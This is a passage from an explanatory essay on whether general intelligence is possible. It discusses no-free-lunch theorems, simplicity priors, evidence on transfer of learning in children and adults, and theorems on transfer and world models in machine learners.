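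They prove a general guarantee for randomly chosen training points. If these are a small fraction of a large and easily described set, then approximately

loss ≤ 2K / m,

where K is the complexity of the true function in bits and m is the number of training points. For a 100-bit function and 10,000 training points out of a million, this gives 2 per cent. The full formula contains constants that Lattimore and Hutter estimate at around 100 to 500 bits each, which would raise the figure to somewhere between 4 and 12 per cent.

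This guarantee covers each function separately, so it does not depend on how likely simple functions are. But it is useful only if the function is simple. A random function on a million points has a complexity of about a million bits. For that complexity, the formula limits the loss to 200, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1. A computer also cannot run this learner exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that standard compression software might approximate it.

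### Why search gains less

The weights that favour 000 and 111 help prediction but not search, because functions that rearrange the same values are still equally likely. If 100 instead had a probability of 1/6 and 001 had a probability of 0, with the other weights unchanged, a search for a 1 would find one on its first try with probability 7/12 if it started at a and 5/12 if it started at c.

A simplicity prior also gives some search algorithms an advantage over others. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* proves that, in a large enough space, some algorithms need to visit fewer points to find the highest value. But the possible gain is limited because some simple functions are very hard to search. A "needle in a haystack" function is 0 everywhere except at one point, where it is 1. With about a million points, specifying the needle's position takes only 20 bits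 and describing the rest takes a few more, whereas a random function with two values needs about a million bits. The prior therefore gives these functions substantial weight, although the points already visited don't indicate where the needle is. If every position is equally likely, any algorithm has to visit about half of the points on average.

Even under a simplicity prior, the average number of visits must grow in proportion to the size of the space. This limit may have little practical importance because the constant of proportionality can be extremely small. For an algorithm that takes 100 bits to describe, one of the proofs gives a constant of the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The space would then need about 10³⁰ points for the guaranteed minimum to reach one visit.

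Needle functions are hard to search but easy to predict, because a learner that answers 0 everywhere is wrong at most once. Someone trying to open a combination lock can predict that almost any given combination will fail, but this does not help them find the one that works. An agent often has to search as well as predict, so a simple world would not make all its problems easy.

### Real data and untrained networks

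Goldblum and colleagues examined whether real data resemble the random problems that dominate the equally weighted average. Random labels can hardly be compressed. A classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can almost never shorten the record of a million random two-valued labels by more than about 1 per cent, even if it learned from those labels.

Real data are more compressible than they would be if all datasets were equally likely. A standard compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, but to only 836.7 megabytes after researchers shuffled its contents. It reduced a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, compared with 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling. If all text collections of that size were equally likely, the probability of one as compressible as the reviews would be a decimal with more than a billion zeros after the point. This disproves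 the assumption of equal likelihood for such data, which probably few people held, but it does not show that a single learner can use the structure in many different kinds of data.

To test that, Goldblum and colleagues gave tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages to convolutional neural networks, which are designed for images. They turned each column of a table into one or more pixels in a small picture. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Neither assumption suits a table, where the order of the columns is arbitrary. The networks still learned to classify the rows well.

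The researchers explain this by the simplicity of what the networks learned. They compressed each trained network and used its compressed length in a standard guarantee:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the length of the network's description in bits, n is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. A network that compresses to 2,000 bits and learns from 100,000 examples has, with 99 per cent confidence, an error on new cases at most 8.3 percentage points above its training error. For the networks trained on tables, guarantees of this kind accounted for most of the accuracy.

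The experiment is good evidence that an inductive bias intended for one field can work in others. Each table had its own newly trained network, so the experiment does not show that a network trained on airline delays can predict clicks. The guarantees also do not show that image networks handle tables as well as methods designed for tables. The results are therefore compatible with LeCun's thought experiment about shuffling the fibres of the optic nerve. He claimed that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well, but a learner with an unsuitable bias can still learn a good deal.

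Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models for a preference for simplicity. They wrote arithmetic formulas that generate number sequences, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, .... GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly than smaller versions did. But this preference could have come from GPT-3's training on a vast amount of text.

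They therefore tested an untrained GPT-2, an older model, with random parameters. It produced sequences of 0s and 1s, and they measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that generates it by repetition. For example, 0, 0, 0 has a complexity of 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1 has a complexity of 2. When the sequences were ten symbols long, untrained models produced simple ones far more often than expected by chance. The table gives the average complexity of 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each source.

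| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.34 |

With so many sequences, even the difference between random choice and the untrained models is statistically beyond doubt, but it is only about 0.36 points. The same average would result if roughly one sequence in 270 repeated a single symbol and all the others were random. Training lowered the average by another 37 to 52 points, so most of the preference for simplicity came from the text. Goldblum and colleagues are right that an untrained network already has a bias towards simple sequences, but the figures do not show that this bias alone would help a learner much.

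They also dispute the lesson, often drawn from the theorems, that an expert must choose a suitable method for each problem. A computer could make the choice by cross-validation, even among 100 million methods. They calculate that with 20,000 examples held back for the comparison, the chosen method's error on new cases would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. (Their own formula gives a smaller gap, 2.4 points.) The methods and the selection procedure together form a single learner that can handle a much wider range of problems than any one of the methods. That learner would still do no better than chance on average if all possible problems were weighted equally.

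### Why should the world be simple?

Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* gives the usual reply to such theorems. For every universe where an action gains five dollars, there is another where it loses five dollars, but the real universe is far more orderly than most possible ones. This has plainly been true so far, but whether it will stay true is again Hume's problem of induction.

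Some theorists try to justify a preference for simplicity by assuming that the world is computable. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* argues that Solomonoff's equal treatment of programs is then the natural choice. But even if a program generated a particular function, it doesn't follow that all programs were equally likely to do so. For example, a phone's operating system is a program, but people designed it rather than choosing its code at random.

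The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor. They object that "simplicity" is vague and people interpret it very differently, and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They add that simplicity and complexity coexist in nature and society, since elementary particles make up galaxies and individual people make up firms and nations. This last point is less persuasive, because simple laws can produce complicated things, just as a short program can produce a long and intricate output.

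Dominitz and Manski's own field provides a better example of how Occam's razor can mislead. In a major US household survey, more than 40 per cent of the income data are missing because people do not answer. The simplest assumption is that these people earn the same as similar people who do, but asking more people in the same way cannot test it. Suppose that 60 per cent of people answer and that half of them earn above a certain amount. The share of the whole population above that amount could be from 30 to 70 per cent, however large the survey. Dominitz and Manski would rather report the predictions of all the plausible hypotheses than choose the simplest. The learner that sees only strings beginning with 0 makes the same kind of mistake when it concludes that every label is 0.

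One defence of Occam's razor, which Dominitz and Manski attribute to Sterkenburg (2025), does not assume that the truth is simple. Arguments of this kind rely on there being few simple rules. For example, a learner can write only 1,024 rules in ten bits. A useless rule, which is right half the time, has about a one-in-a-million chance of fitting 20 random examples. Even if all 1,024 rules were useless, the chance that any of them would fit is only about one in a thousand. But there are about a billion 30-bit rules, and if they were all useless, about a thousand would fit by luck. A good fit is therefore much better evidence for a short rule than for a long one. If the truth is complicated, the learner will usually find that no short rule fits.

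This is a good reason to try simple rules first, whatever the world is like. It doesn't answer Wolpert's objection that such calculations don't give the expected error for the data a learner actually has. It also requires examples that are representative of future cases, which the survey's respondents may not be.

Nobody has a fully satisfactory explanation of why simplicity should be a good guide, but this does not support the argument against general intelligence. To show that general intelligence is impossible, one would have to show that the world has too little structure to learn from, and the theorems do not address that question. Scepticism about induction does not support the argument either, because if past patterns were no guide to the future, we could not use them to predict that AI research will fail.

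### General over which tasks?

If tasks have unequal weights, someone has to choose the weights. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning without a set of tasks, a probability for each, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources.

The central proof is short. Suppose an agent scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three tasks. Its average score is close to 0.9 if the first task is almost certain to come up, and close to 0.1 if the third is. The highest average it can reach under every possible distribution is only 0.1, because a distribution can put all its weight on the worst task.

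Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from being an AGI. But the theorem behind this claim requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose an AGI must succeed on 95 per cent of tasks and a system succeeds on 99 per cent. Moving 6 per cent of the distribution's weight to a task that the system fails would reduce its success to about 93 per cent and disqualify it. Moving 1 per cent would reduce its success only to about 98 per cent, so it would still qualify.

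Majumdar is right that an average needs weights, but many claims about generality do not need exact ones. For example, knowing that constant functions are more common than 001 and 110 is enough to prefer the learner that expects repetition on the three points.

Generality can be real even if it depends on a set of tasks, because "general" can describe a wide but limited range. But people who call a system generally intelligent should be able to say which tasks they mean.

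### The finite-energy argument

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that, with a finite amount of energy, an approach that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will do better than one that spreads its energy over infinitely many, because the energy available for each task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. They present this as another way of stating the no-free-lunch theorem.

Goldfeder and colleagues' claim about resources does not follow from the no-free-lunch theorems. The theorems for learning and search ignore energy and computing time, so they apply equally to a learner with unlimited resources. Specialists also have no advantage when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. More energy would not help there, because random labels cannot be predicted. Their claim could still be true, even in a highly structured world.

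Their claim depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose ten tasks share a part that takes 50 units of energy to learn, and each also has its own part that takes 5. A system that learns all ten needs 50 + 10 × 5 = 100 units. A specialist that starts from nothing needs 55 units, so ten need 550. With 100 units, one could train either the generalist or a single specialist.

The argument can fail even for infinitely many tasks if the tasks share structure. A child who has learned long addition can add any two numbers, given enough time and paper. There are infinitely many such sums, so the effort spent on learning is zero per sum, but the child can still do any of them because one method works for all. If every task required some knowledge of its own, however, a finite learner could master only finitely many.

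Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share structure. They add that the tasks can compete for a network's capacity or push its parameters in conflicting directions, so that learning one worsens performance on another. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and the learner, and only experiments can show which.

Another argument against general intelligence is that many standard planning problems require an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, and a specialist can avoid those cases by restricting itself to certain environments. This is a sound reason not to expect fast solutions to every planning problem. But a generalist can take the same shortcuts if it recognises which kind of environment it is in, and it does not have to solve the worst cases to plan as well as people do.

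A limit stronger than the no-free-lunch theorems is worth taking seriously. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes what one might look like. Suppose that a mind has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each on a scale from 0 to 100, that its overall power is the product of the three, and that minds with abilities of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised mind is the best choice. Combining a social specialist with a spatial one might not help, because the two could interfere with each other. If the result was (21, 21, 5), its power would be 2,205, less than either specialist's 2,500.

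These numbers are invented, and the post's author is still convinced that general intelligence is possible, but they show that the outcome depends on how well different abilities work together. In one small test, Goldblum and colleagues combined two image networks, one better with small data sets and the other with large ones. They averaged the networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger network. The combination did well on both small and large data sets, though it required running two networks instead of one.

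A commenter on the blog post argued against a strong limit by pointing out that people can become chemical engineers or programmers. The author replied that such achievements depend on knowledge that societies have built up over a long time. This helps explain where the knowledge came from, but each student still has to learn it in a few years.

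## How far learning carries over in people

To find out whether improving one ability improves others, researchers have to train people in one ability and test them on another. Correlations between mental tests are not enough, because people may differ in talent from the start.

### Shared elements

In the nineteenth century, many teachers defended Latin and geometry by arguing that they trained the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this kind of claim in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. They asked people to guess the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres, and told them the true area after each guess. People's guesses became much more accurate, but they improved less on areas they had not practised, and usually less still when the shape was different. In another experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained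 both e and s, then tried marking other kinds of words.

Skill was patchy even within the practised range. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for rectangles of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for rectangles of 42. Any one such gap could be luck, but four of the six sets of results that the psychologists analysed had far more large gaps than chance could explain.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that words like "attention" and "observation" do not name single powers that practice can strengthen. In their view, training in one task helps with another only where the two share identical elements. These can be ideas or habits as well as physical features. For example, someone who finds that he underestimates the size of rectangles may start adding a little to every guess, which also helps him with triangles.

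The theory is hard to test unless one can identify the elements in advance. Otherwise its defenders can explain any transfer by saying the tasks must have shared something, and any failure by saying they did not. In 1989 Mark Singley and John Anderson made the theory more precise by treating each element as an if-then rule in a model of the learner's mind. They could then predict how much learning one text editor would help with another by counting the rules the two had in common.

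Thorndike and Woodworth also noted that their experiments tested how well people performed, not how fast they could improve. Earlier training might help someone learn a new task faster even if they start out no better at it. Most later studies have the same limitation.

### Training memory, chess and music

Psychologists call transfer between similar tasks *near transfer* and transfer between very different ones *far transfer*. Practice at remembering letters produces near transfer if it improves memory for numbers, and far transfer if it improves reasoning or mathematics.

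Chess players score about half a standard deviation (seven or eight IQ points) higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, asked whether chess causes this advantage. They pooled experiments that taught children chess or music, or trained their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. On average, the trained children did better than the others on tests of thinking skills and schoolwork, by 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory.

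But the measured advantage depends heavily on what the other children were doing. In a *passive* control group, they carry on as usual. In an *active* one, they do some other new activity, so that excitement and the expectation of improvement affect them as well as the trained children. The table gives the trained children's average advantage in standard deviations.

| Training and outcome | Passive control group | Active control group |
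|---|---|---|
| Music, far transfer | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, far transfer | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, near transfer | 0.46 | 0.44 |

In studies with active control groups, far transfer almost disappears, while near transfer is hardly affected. Only one chess study had an active control group, and it found an advantage of 0.10. Sala and Gobet conclude that clever people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it, and that there is little evidence that chess makes people cleverer.

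*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) then combined meta-analyses covering 332 samples and nearly 22,000 people of all ages. It also included video games and games that involve physical exercise. Gobet and Sala (2022), summarising the results in *Cognitive Training*, report an average far-transfer effect of 0.12 standard deviations before any corrections. The effect fell to 0.00 when they used only active control groups and corrected for *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than negative ones. After the same corrections, near transfer from working-memory training was still 0.19 standard deviations.

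Small studies help to explain the early enthusiasm. The typical experiment had about 20 people in each group, enough to reliably detect only effects close to a whole standard deviation or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people in each group.

The figure of 0.00 is less exact than it looks. Sala and colleagues generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero when one of their statistical tests found no clear sign of an effect. This pulls the results towards zero and makes different kinds of training look more alike. The evidence rules out large benefits, but it does not justify calling the lack of far transfer an "invariant of human cognition".

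Gobet and Sala also reject the idea that training helps some people and not others. If the average effect is zero, they argue, training can help some people only by harming others. This would follow if the average were known to be exactly zero. But if a tenth of people gained 0.3 standard deviations and everyone else gained nothing, the average would be 0.03, which these studies could not distinguish from zero.

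Another meta-analysis, by Au and colleagues, found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups. Gobet and Sala reply that it counted some studies more than once and mixed near with far transfer. The second point is strong, because the type of control group makes almost no difference to near transfer, so including near transfer would hide a difference in far transfer.

### What schooling does to IQ

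School is a much longer course of training. Pupils who stay in education longer have higher IQs, but this could be because education raises IQ or because cleverer pupils stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets from studies that tried to separate the two explanations.

Some of the studies compared children born just before a school cut-off date with those born just after it, who are almost the same age but start school a year later. Others used changes in the law. From 1955 to 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but some areas made the change earlier than others. The army tested young men's IQs at about 19, so economists could compare more than 100,000 men from areas with the old and new rules. They estimated that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by 3.7 points (reported in Ritchie,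 Bates and Deary, 2015, *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*).

*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the meta-analysis's average for each kind of study: 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education. It questions the last figure, which comes from comparing pupils who had the same IQ score before some of them went to university. Test scores depend partly on luck. Suppose that future university students have an average true IQ of 110 and other pupils 100, and that within each group a fifth of the variation in scores is luck. Among pupils who score 105, the future students will have an average true IQ of 106 and the others 104. The future students will therefore average two points more on a later test even if university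 has no effect on their IQ.

The other two estimates do not depend on matching pupils by an earlier score, and they are large compared with the results of cognitive training. On the usual IQ scale, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, 5.23 points is 0.35 standard deviations.

Yet a higher IQ score need not mean a higher *g*. In the earlier three-test example, vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles had loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on *g*. If schooling raised *g* by half a standard deviation, the three scores would rise by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If schooling taught only words and sums, vocabulary and arithmetic might rise by 0.5 while puzzles stayed the same. The average gain would be similar in both cases, but it would be spread differently across the tests.

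Ritchie, Bates and Deary looked for this pattern in about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took a range of tests at about 70. In the best-fitting model, education raised scores on particular tests directly, with no effect through *g*. The study covered only one group of people. It also matched them by an earlier score, so the objection about luck applies here too.

Other results suggest that school has fairly broad benefits. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, again using the dates on which children start school. More schooling raised scores for working memory and for reasoning about new problems, as well as for acquired knowledge. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests several possible reasons. School may exercise memory and reasoning, but it may also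 teach children better strategies and make them better at taking tests.

The effect of schooling on IQ scores does not clearly contradict the theory of shared elements. A pupil spends years reading, calculating, following instructions and sitting still to answer questions, and an IQ test requires all of these. Many small pieces of near transfer could add up to a broad improvement in test scores. If so, the failure of short training courses does not show that nothing can raise a wide range of abilities.

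### The same logic in different settings

Transfer can also fail between two versions of the same problem. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other."

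The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant because the rule does not say what must be behind an even number. Usually fewer than one person in ten gets this right, and most choose either the A alone or the A and the 4.

Richard Griggs and James Cox tried a social version in 1982. Each card represents a person in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The cards show beer, cola, 22 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The people to check are the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Of 40 students, 29 solved this version and none solved an abstract one.

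Leda Cosmides argued in 1989 that people had evolved a specialised ability to detect cheats, meaning those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Familiarity alone could not explain her results, because people also did well with rules from invented cultures, such as one allowing only men with tattoos to eat a certain root. When she reversed the wording of such rules, most people still chose the cards that would expose a cheat, even though those cards were no longer logically correct.

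Critics point out that people also do well with safety rules, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood, which involve no cheating. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn a general scheme for permissions and obligations from everyday life. The versions also differ in more than their setting, since people must judge whether a rule is true in the abstract one and find who is breaking it in the social one. The experiments show that logical form alone poorly predicts how hard people will find a problem, but the evidence for an evolved cheat detector is weaker.

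*g* also plays some role, and it seems to matter more when a problem gives people nothing familiar to work with. In 1998 Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that students who solved abstract versions had higher university entrance scores than those who did not, but scores differed little between those who solved the drinking-age version and those who did not.

### Street arithmetic in Brazil

Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann found a similar split in arithmetic in 1985. They studied five children, with an average age of 11, who sold goods on the streets of Recife, Brazil. The researchers posed as customers and asked what various purchases would cost. The children answered 98 per cent correctly. They later took a formal test based on the same calculations. They got 74 per cent right when the problems came with a short story, but only 37 per cent when they were bare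 sums.

One child had to work out the price of four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. He knew that three cost 105, added another 35 and correctly answered 140. In the formal test he used the school method for 35 × 4. He multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20 and carried the 2, but added it to the 3 before multiplying by 4 instead of afterwards, and got 200. He evidently understood the quantities, but he switched procedures when the problem looked like a school exercise.

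### Market and school arithmetic in India

Five children are too few to support a general conclusion. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren in Delhi with no selling experience.

In the first two studies, researchers posing as customers bought unusual amounts of two goods from each working child. A typical purchase was 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The child had to work out that these cost 16 and 21 rupees, add them to get 37, and give 163 rupees in change from a 200-rupee note. Among 201 children in Kolkata, between 95 and 98 per cent got the total right by their second attempt, and most used no paper.

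The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the children a standard Indian school test. Only 54 per cent could subtract one two-digit number from another, and 32 per cent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. When the researchers asked similar questions aloud, 43 per cent could subtract and 3 per cent could divide, so reading was not the main obstacle. Most of the children had been at school long enough to have studied both operations.

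In Delhi, the researchers gave the same tests to 400 working children and 200 schoolchildren of similar age. The schoolchildren also sold plastic goods in a pretend market in their classroom.

| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales, in a real or pretend market | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Five hypothetical sales, average | 76% | 96% |
| School subtraction | 51% | 76% |
| School division | 15% | 56% |

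The results for the hypothetical sales don't fit a simple contrast between market children and schoolchildren. The schoolchildren did better on these problems, but about three-quarters of them used pen and paper. Some wrote out 24 × 8 as a column of eight 24s, or made tally marks and counted them. They could often solve a market problem if they had time to work this way.

In a third study, children worked without paper. In a pretend market with a time limit, 10 per cent of schoolchildren gave the right change, while 85 per cent of working children handled real sales correctly. Both groups also heard a story about a boy called Vishal, who takes 200 rupees to market. Peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and he buys 450 grams, while tomatoes cost 90 rupees a kilogram and he buys 200 grams. The children had to work out how much money he had left (200 − 45 − 18 = 137 rupees). On their first attempt,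 36 per cent of working children and 1 per cent of schoolchildren found the answer. Schoolchildren did better on abstract subtraction and division, which 59 per cent of them answered correctly, compared with 45 per cent of working children.

The working children were calculating prices, not just recalling them. In Delhi, 88 per cent could work out the cost of their own goods at a new price, though only 61 per cent succeeded with two goods sold in unfamiliar units. Many broke a hard sum into easier ones, such as treating 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus 43. They had not mastered the multiplication methods taught in school, although these also split a multiplication into parts and add the results.

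### Why the arithmetic did not carry over

Banerjee and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Working children did no better on the exercises when the researchers paid them 10 rupees for each right answer. Encouragement, or starting with market problems, seemed to lower their stress but did not improve their subtraction. Hints to round numbers or imagine a sum as a sale made no clear difference. The researchers think working children respond to school-like questions by trying school methods they have only half learned, as the Brazilian child did with his coconuts. Schoolchildren know only the written methods, which are too slow for a market.

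The comparison somewhat exaggerates the failure. In the second and third studies, the researchers accepted market prices that a child had rounded by up to five rupees, as Indian shopkeepers often do, while a school sum normally has one right answer. The market purchases also required multiplication, addition and subtraction but no long division, so a child who fails at division may never have needed it. When the researchers used the same numbers in both versions of addition and multiplication problems, working children got 72 per cent right with a concrete setting and 64 per cent without one. Removing the concrete setting therefore makes some difference, but much less than the contrast between the market and the school test suggests.

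The two groups also differ in ways other than work. In the second study, for example, the Delhi schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead. Comparing working children with each other avoids part of this problem. Those still at school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the story about Vishal, where those who had left scored 2 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval from 8 points lower to 12 points higher). This is good evidence that schooling had done little to improve their market arithmetic.

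### What the theories predict

If *g* is a single fixed capacity, practising chess should not raise scores on other tests, so the training results are as expected. The Indian results are also compatible with *g*, because practice can shift a whole group's average while the children with higher *g* still do better within each group. But they count against using one arithmetic test to measure a general ability with numbers, because the group that did better on the school test did worse in the market.

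Mutualism, the theory that growth in one ability promotes growth in others, predicts some far transfer. In the earlier model with three abilities, a gain in one raised each of the others by a quarter as much. If working-memory training improves memory by 0.44 standard deviations, other abilities should eventually gain about 0.11. With active control groups, Sala and Gobet found a gain of 0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.15, which does not rule out the model. The later estimate of zero is harder to reconcile with the model. However, both theory and common sense suggest that such growth takes time, and Sala and colleagues counted only tests taken immediately after training.

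Most of these findings fit the view that the mind is a set of specialised abilities. The broad effects of schooling are harder to explain on that view, especially the gains in working memory and reasoning. Evolution alone also doesn't explain why one child can calculate in a market and another only on paper. Both presumably inherited the same basic sense of number, so their specialisation must come largely from what they practised.

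Chollet distinguishes skill from the ability to acquire it, so he would not be surprised that a skill stays narrow. But he also treats a person's skill at chess as evidence of a general ability to learn. The market children had learned rapid mental arithmetic, yet most had spent years at school without learning to divide. Chollet could reasonably blame the teaching for that failure. To test his theory fairly, researchers would have to teach both groups something new and measure how quickly they learned it, rather than give them a single hint.

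Universal intelligence does not predict how people transfer what they learn. An ideal learner like AIXI, given enough experience of both settings, should exploit the arithmetic they share. The children mostly did not, so regularities in the world are not enough for transfer. The learner also has to represent the two problems in a way that makes their common structure usable.

This is also a difficulty for Thorndike and Woodworth's theory, which seems to predict a good deal of transfer between a market sale and a school sum, since the two can involve the same numbers and operations. Its defenders can reply that the relevant elements are the steps in the child's head, and that adding up coconuts shares few steps with carrying digits on paper. That is plausible, but it means that nobody can say which elements two problems share without knowing how the child solves them.

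## How far learning carries over in machines

A researcher who trains a small program can choose all of its training data, and so can test explanations of transfer that are hard to test in people. The researchers who tested market children in Kolkata and Delhi, for example, could not list everything the children had already learned. Mathematicians have also proved limits on how badly transfer can fail.

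### Moving a rule to a new task

Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known of these limits in 2010. A learner finds a rule for an old task and then uses it unchanged on a new one. The theorem is that

error on the new task ≤ error on the old task + D + λ,

where D measures how much the cases in the two tasks differ and λ measures how badly the best single rule fits both.

Two rules that the learner can use may disagree at different rates on old and new cases. D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of rules. λ is the lowest sum of old and new errors that any one rule can achieve.

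Suppose a program learns when to pick cucumbers, using rules such as "pick it if it is longer than 20 centimetres". The right length is 20 in both of a farmer's fields, so λ is 0. In the first field, the cucumbers are evenly spread between 10 and 20 centimetres, so none is ready. The program learns a length of 25 centimetres there and makes no mistakes. In the second field, they are evenly spread between 12 and 22 centimetres, and the program misses the fifth that are ready. The rules "20" and "25" give the same answers for every cucumber in the first field but different answers for a fifth of those in the second. No other pair of rules has a larger gap between the fields, so D is 0.2. The theorem's upper limit on the error in the second field is 0 + 0.2 + 0, which equals the program's actual error.

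To prove this, let h be the learner's rule and h* the rule that fits both tasks best. On the new task, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on the new task than on the old one, and on the old task they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on the new task is therefore at most its error on the old task, plus D, plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors on the two tasks.

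If both tasks have the same cases but opposite labels, D is 0, but any rule that is right about a case in one task is wrong about it in the other, so λ is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. A learner can estimate D from unlabelled cases of both tasks, but it needs some labels from the new task to estimate λ. Anyone who expects transfer without such labels is therefore assuming that some available rule fits both tasks, which is an inductive bias.

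The theorem is compatible with the no-free-lunch results. If a learner can use any rule and none of the old cases recurs, two rules could disagree on every old case but agree on every new one. D is then 1, so the theorem again gives no guarantee. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, so transfer may still succeed when D or λ is large.

### Sharing and interference

A learner can also train on several tasks together. Suppose a courier firm wants to estimate the average delivery time in each of two towns. Delivery times in each town have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the true averages differ by 2 minutes. With ten deliveries from each town, separate estimates each have an expected squared error of 100/10 = 10. Pooling all twenty deliveries halves this to 5, but adds 1 because the pooled estimate is on average one minute too high for one town and one minute too low for the other.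 Pooling therefore reduces the expected squared error from 10 to 6.

With 100 deliveries from each town, separate estimates have an expected squared error of 1 and the pooled estimate has 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so pooling is less accurate. Pooling is also less accurate with only ten deliveries from each town if the towns differ by 6 minutes, because its error rises to 5 + 9 = 14. Sharing helps most when tasks are alike and data are scarce. A neural network can avoid part of the conflict between tasks by sharing some parameters and keeping others separate.

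Tasks can interfere even when they do not contradict each other. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly lost the ability to do the first, because both depended on the same parameters. Mixing old examples in with the new ones usually prevents this, so the order of training matters as well as its content.

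### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

Tasks that set different goals in the same environment share its rules. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must, in effect, have learned those rules.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always observe which one it is in. In each state, an action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal may have several steps, such as reaching one place, then another, then pulling a lever. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

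Let P be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some other state. The theorem is that one can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and goals can have 200 steps, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the truth.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with a probability of 0.3. The agent must press a red or a blue button and then pull the lever 100 times. It succeeds with red if the door opens at most k times, and with blue if the door opens more than k times. A capable agent presses blue if k is 10 and red if k is 50. It switches when k is around 30, which reveals the probability. An agent that pursues only one-step goals never has to compare such chances, and Richens and colleagues show that it needs no model of this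 kind.

The theorem assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible on every goal in the class, which no real agent is known to do in a complicated environment. An observer can reconstruct the probabilities from the agent's choices however the agent makes them, so the theorem does not show that the agent stores a separate simulation that an engineer could find and remove. The result also covers only a single environment. A good model of that environment helps with new goals there, but if the rules change, the agent must relearn at least some of them.

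### Sudoku with changing rules

*Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) tested what happens when the rules change. Its worlds are puzzles on a 6 × 6 grid. As in Sudoku, every row and column must contain each number from 1 to 6 once. Each world adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. One rule requires every 2 × 3 box to contain all six numbers. Another requires each number in row 6 to be three higher than the number in the same column of row 1, with 1 following 6.

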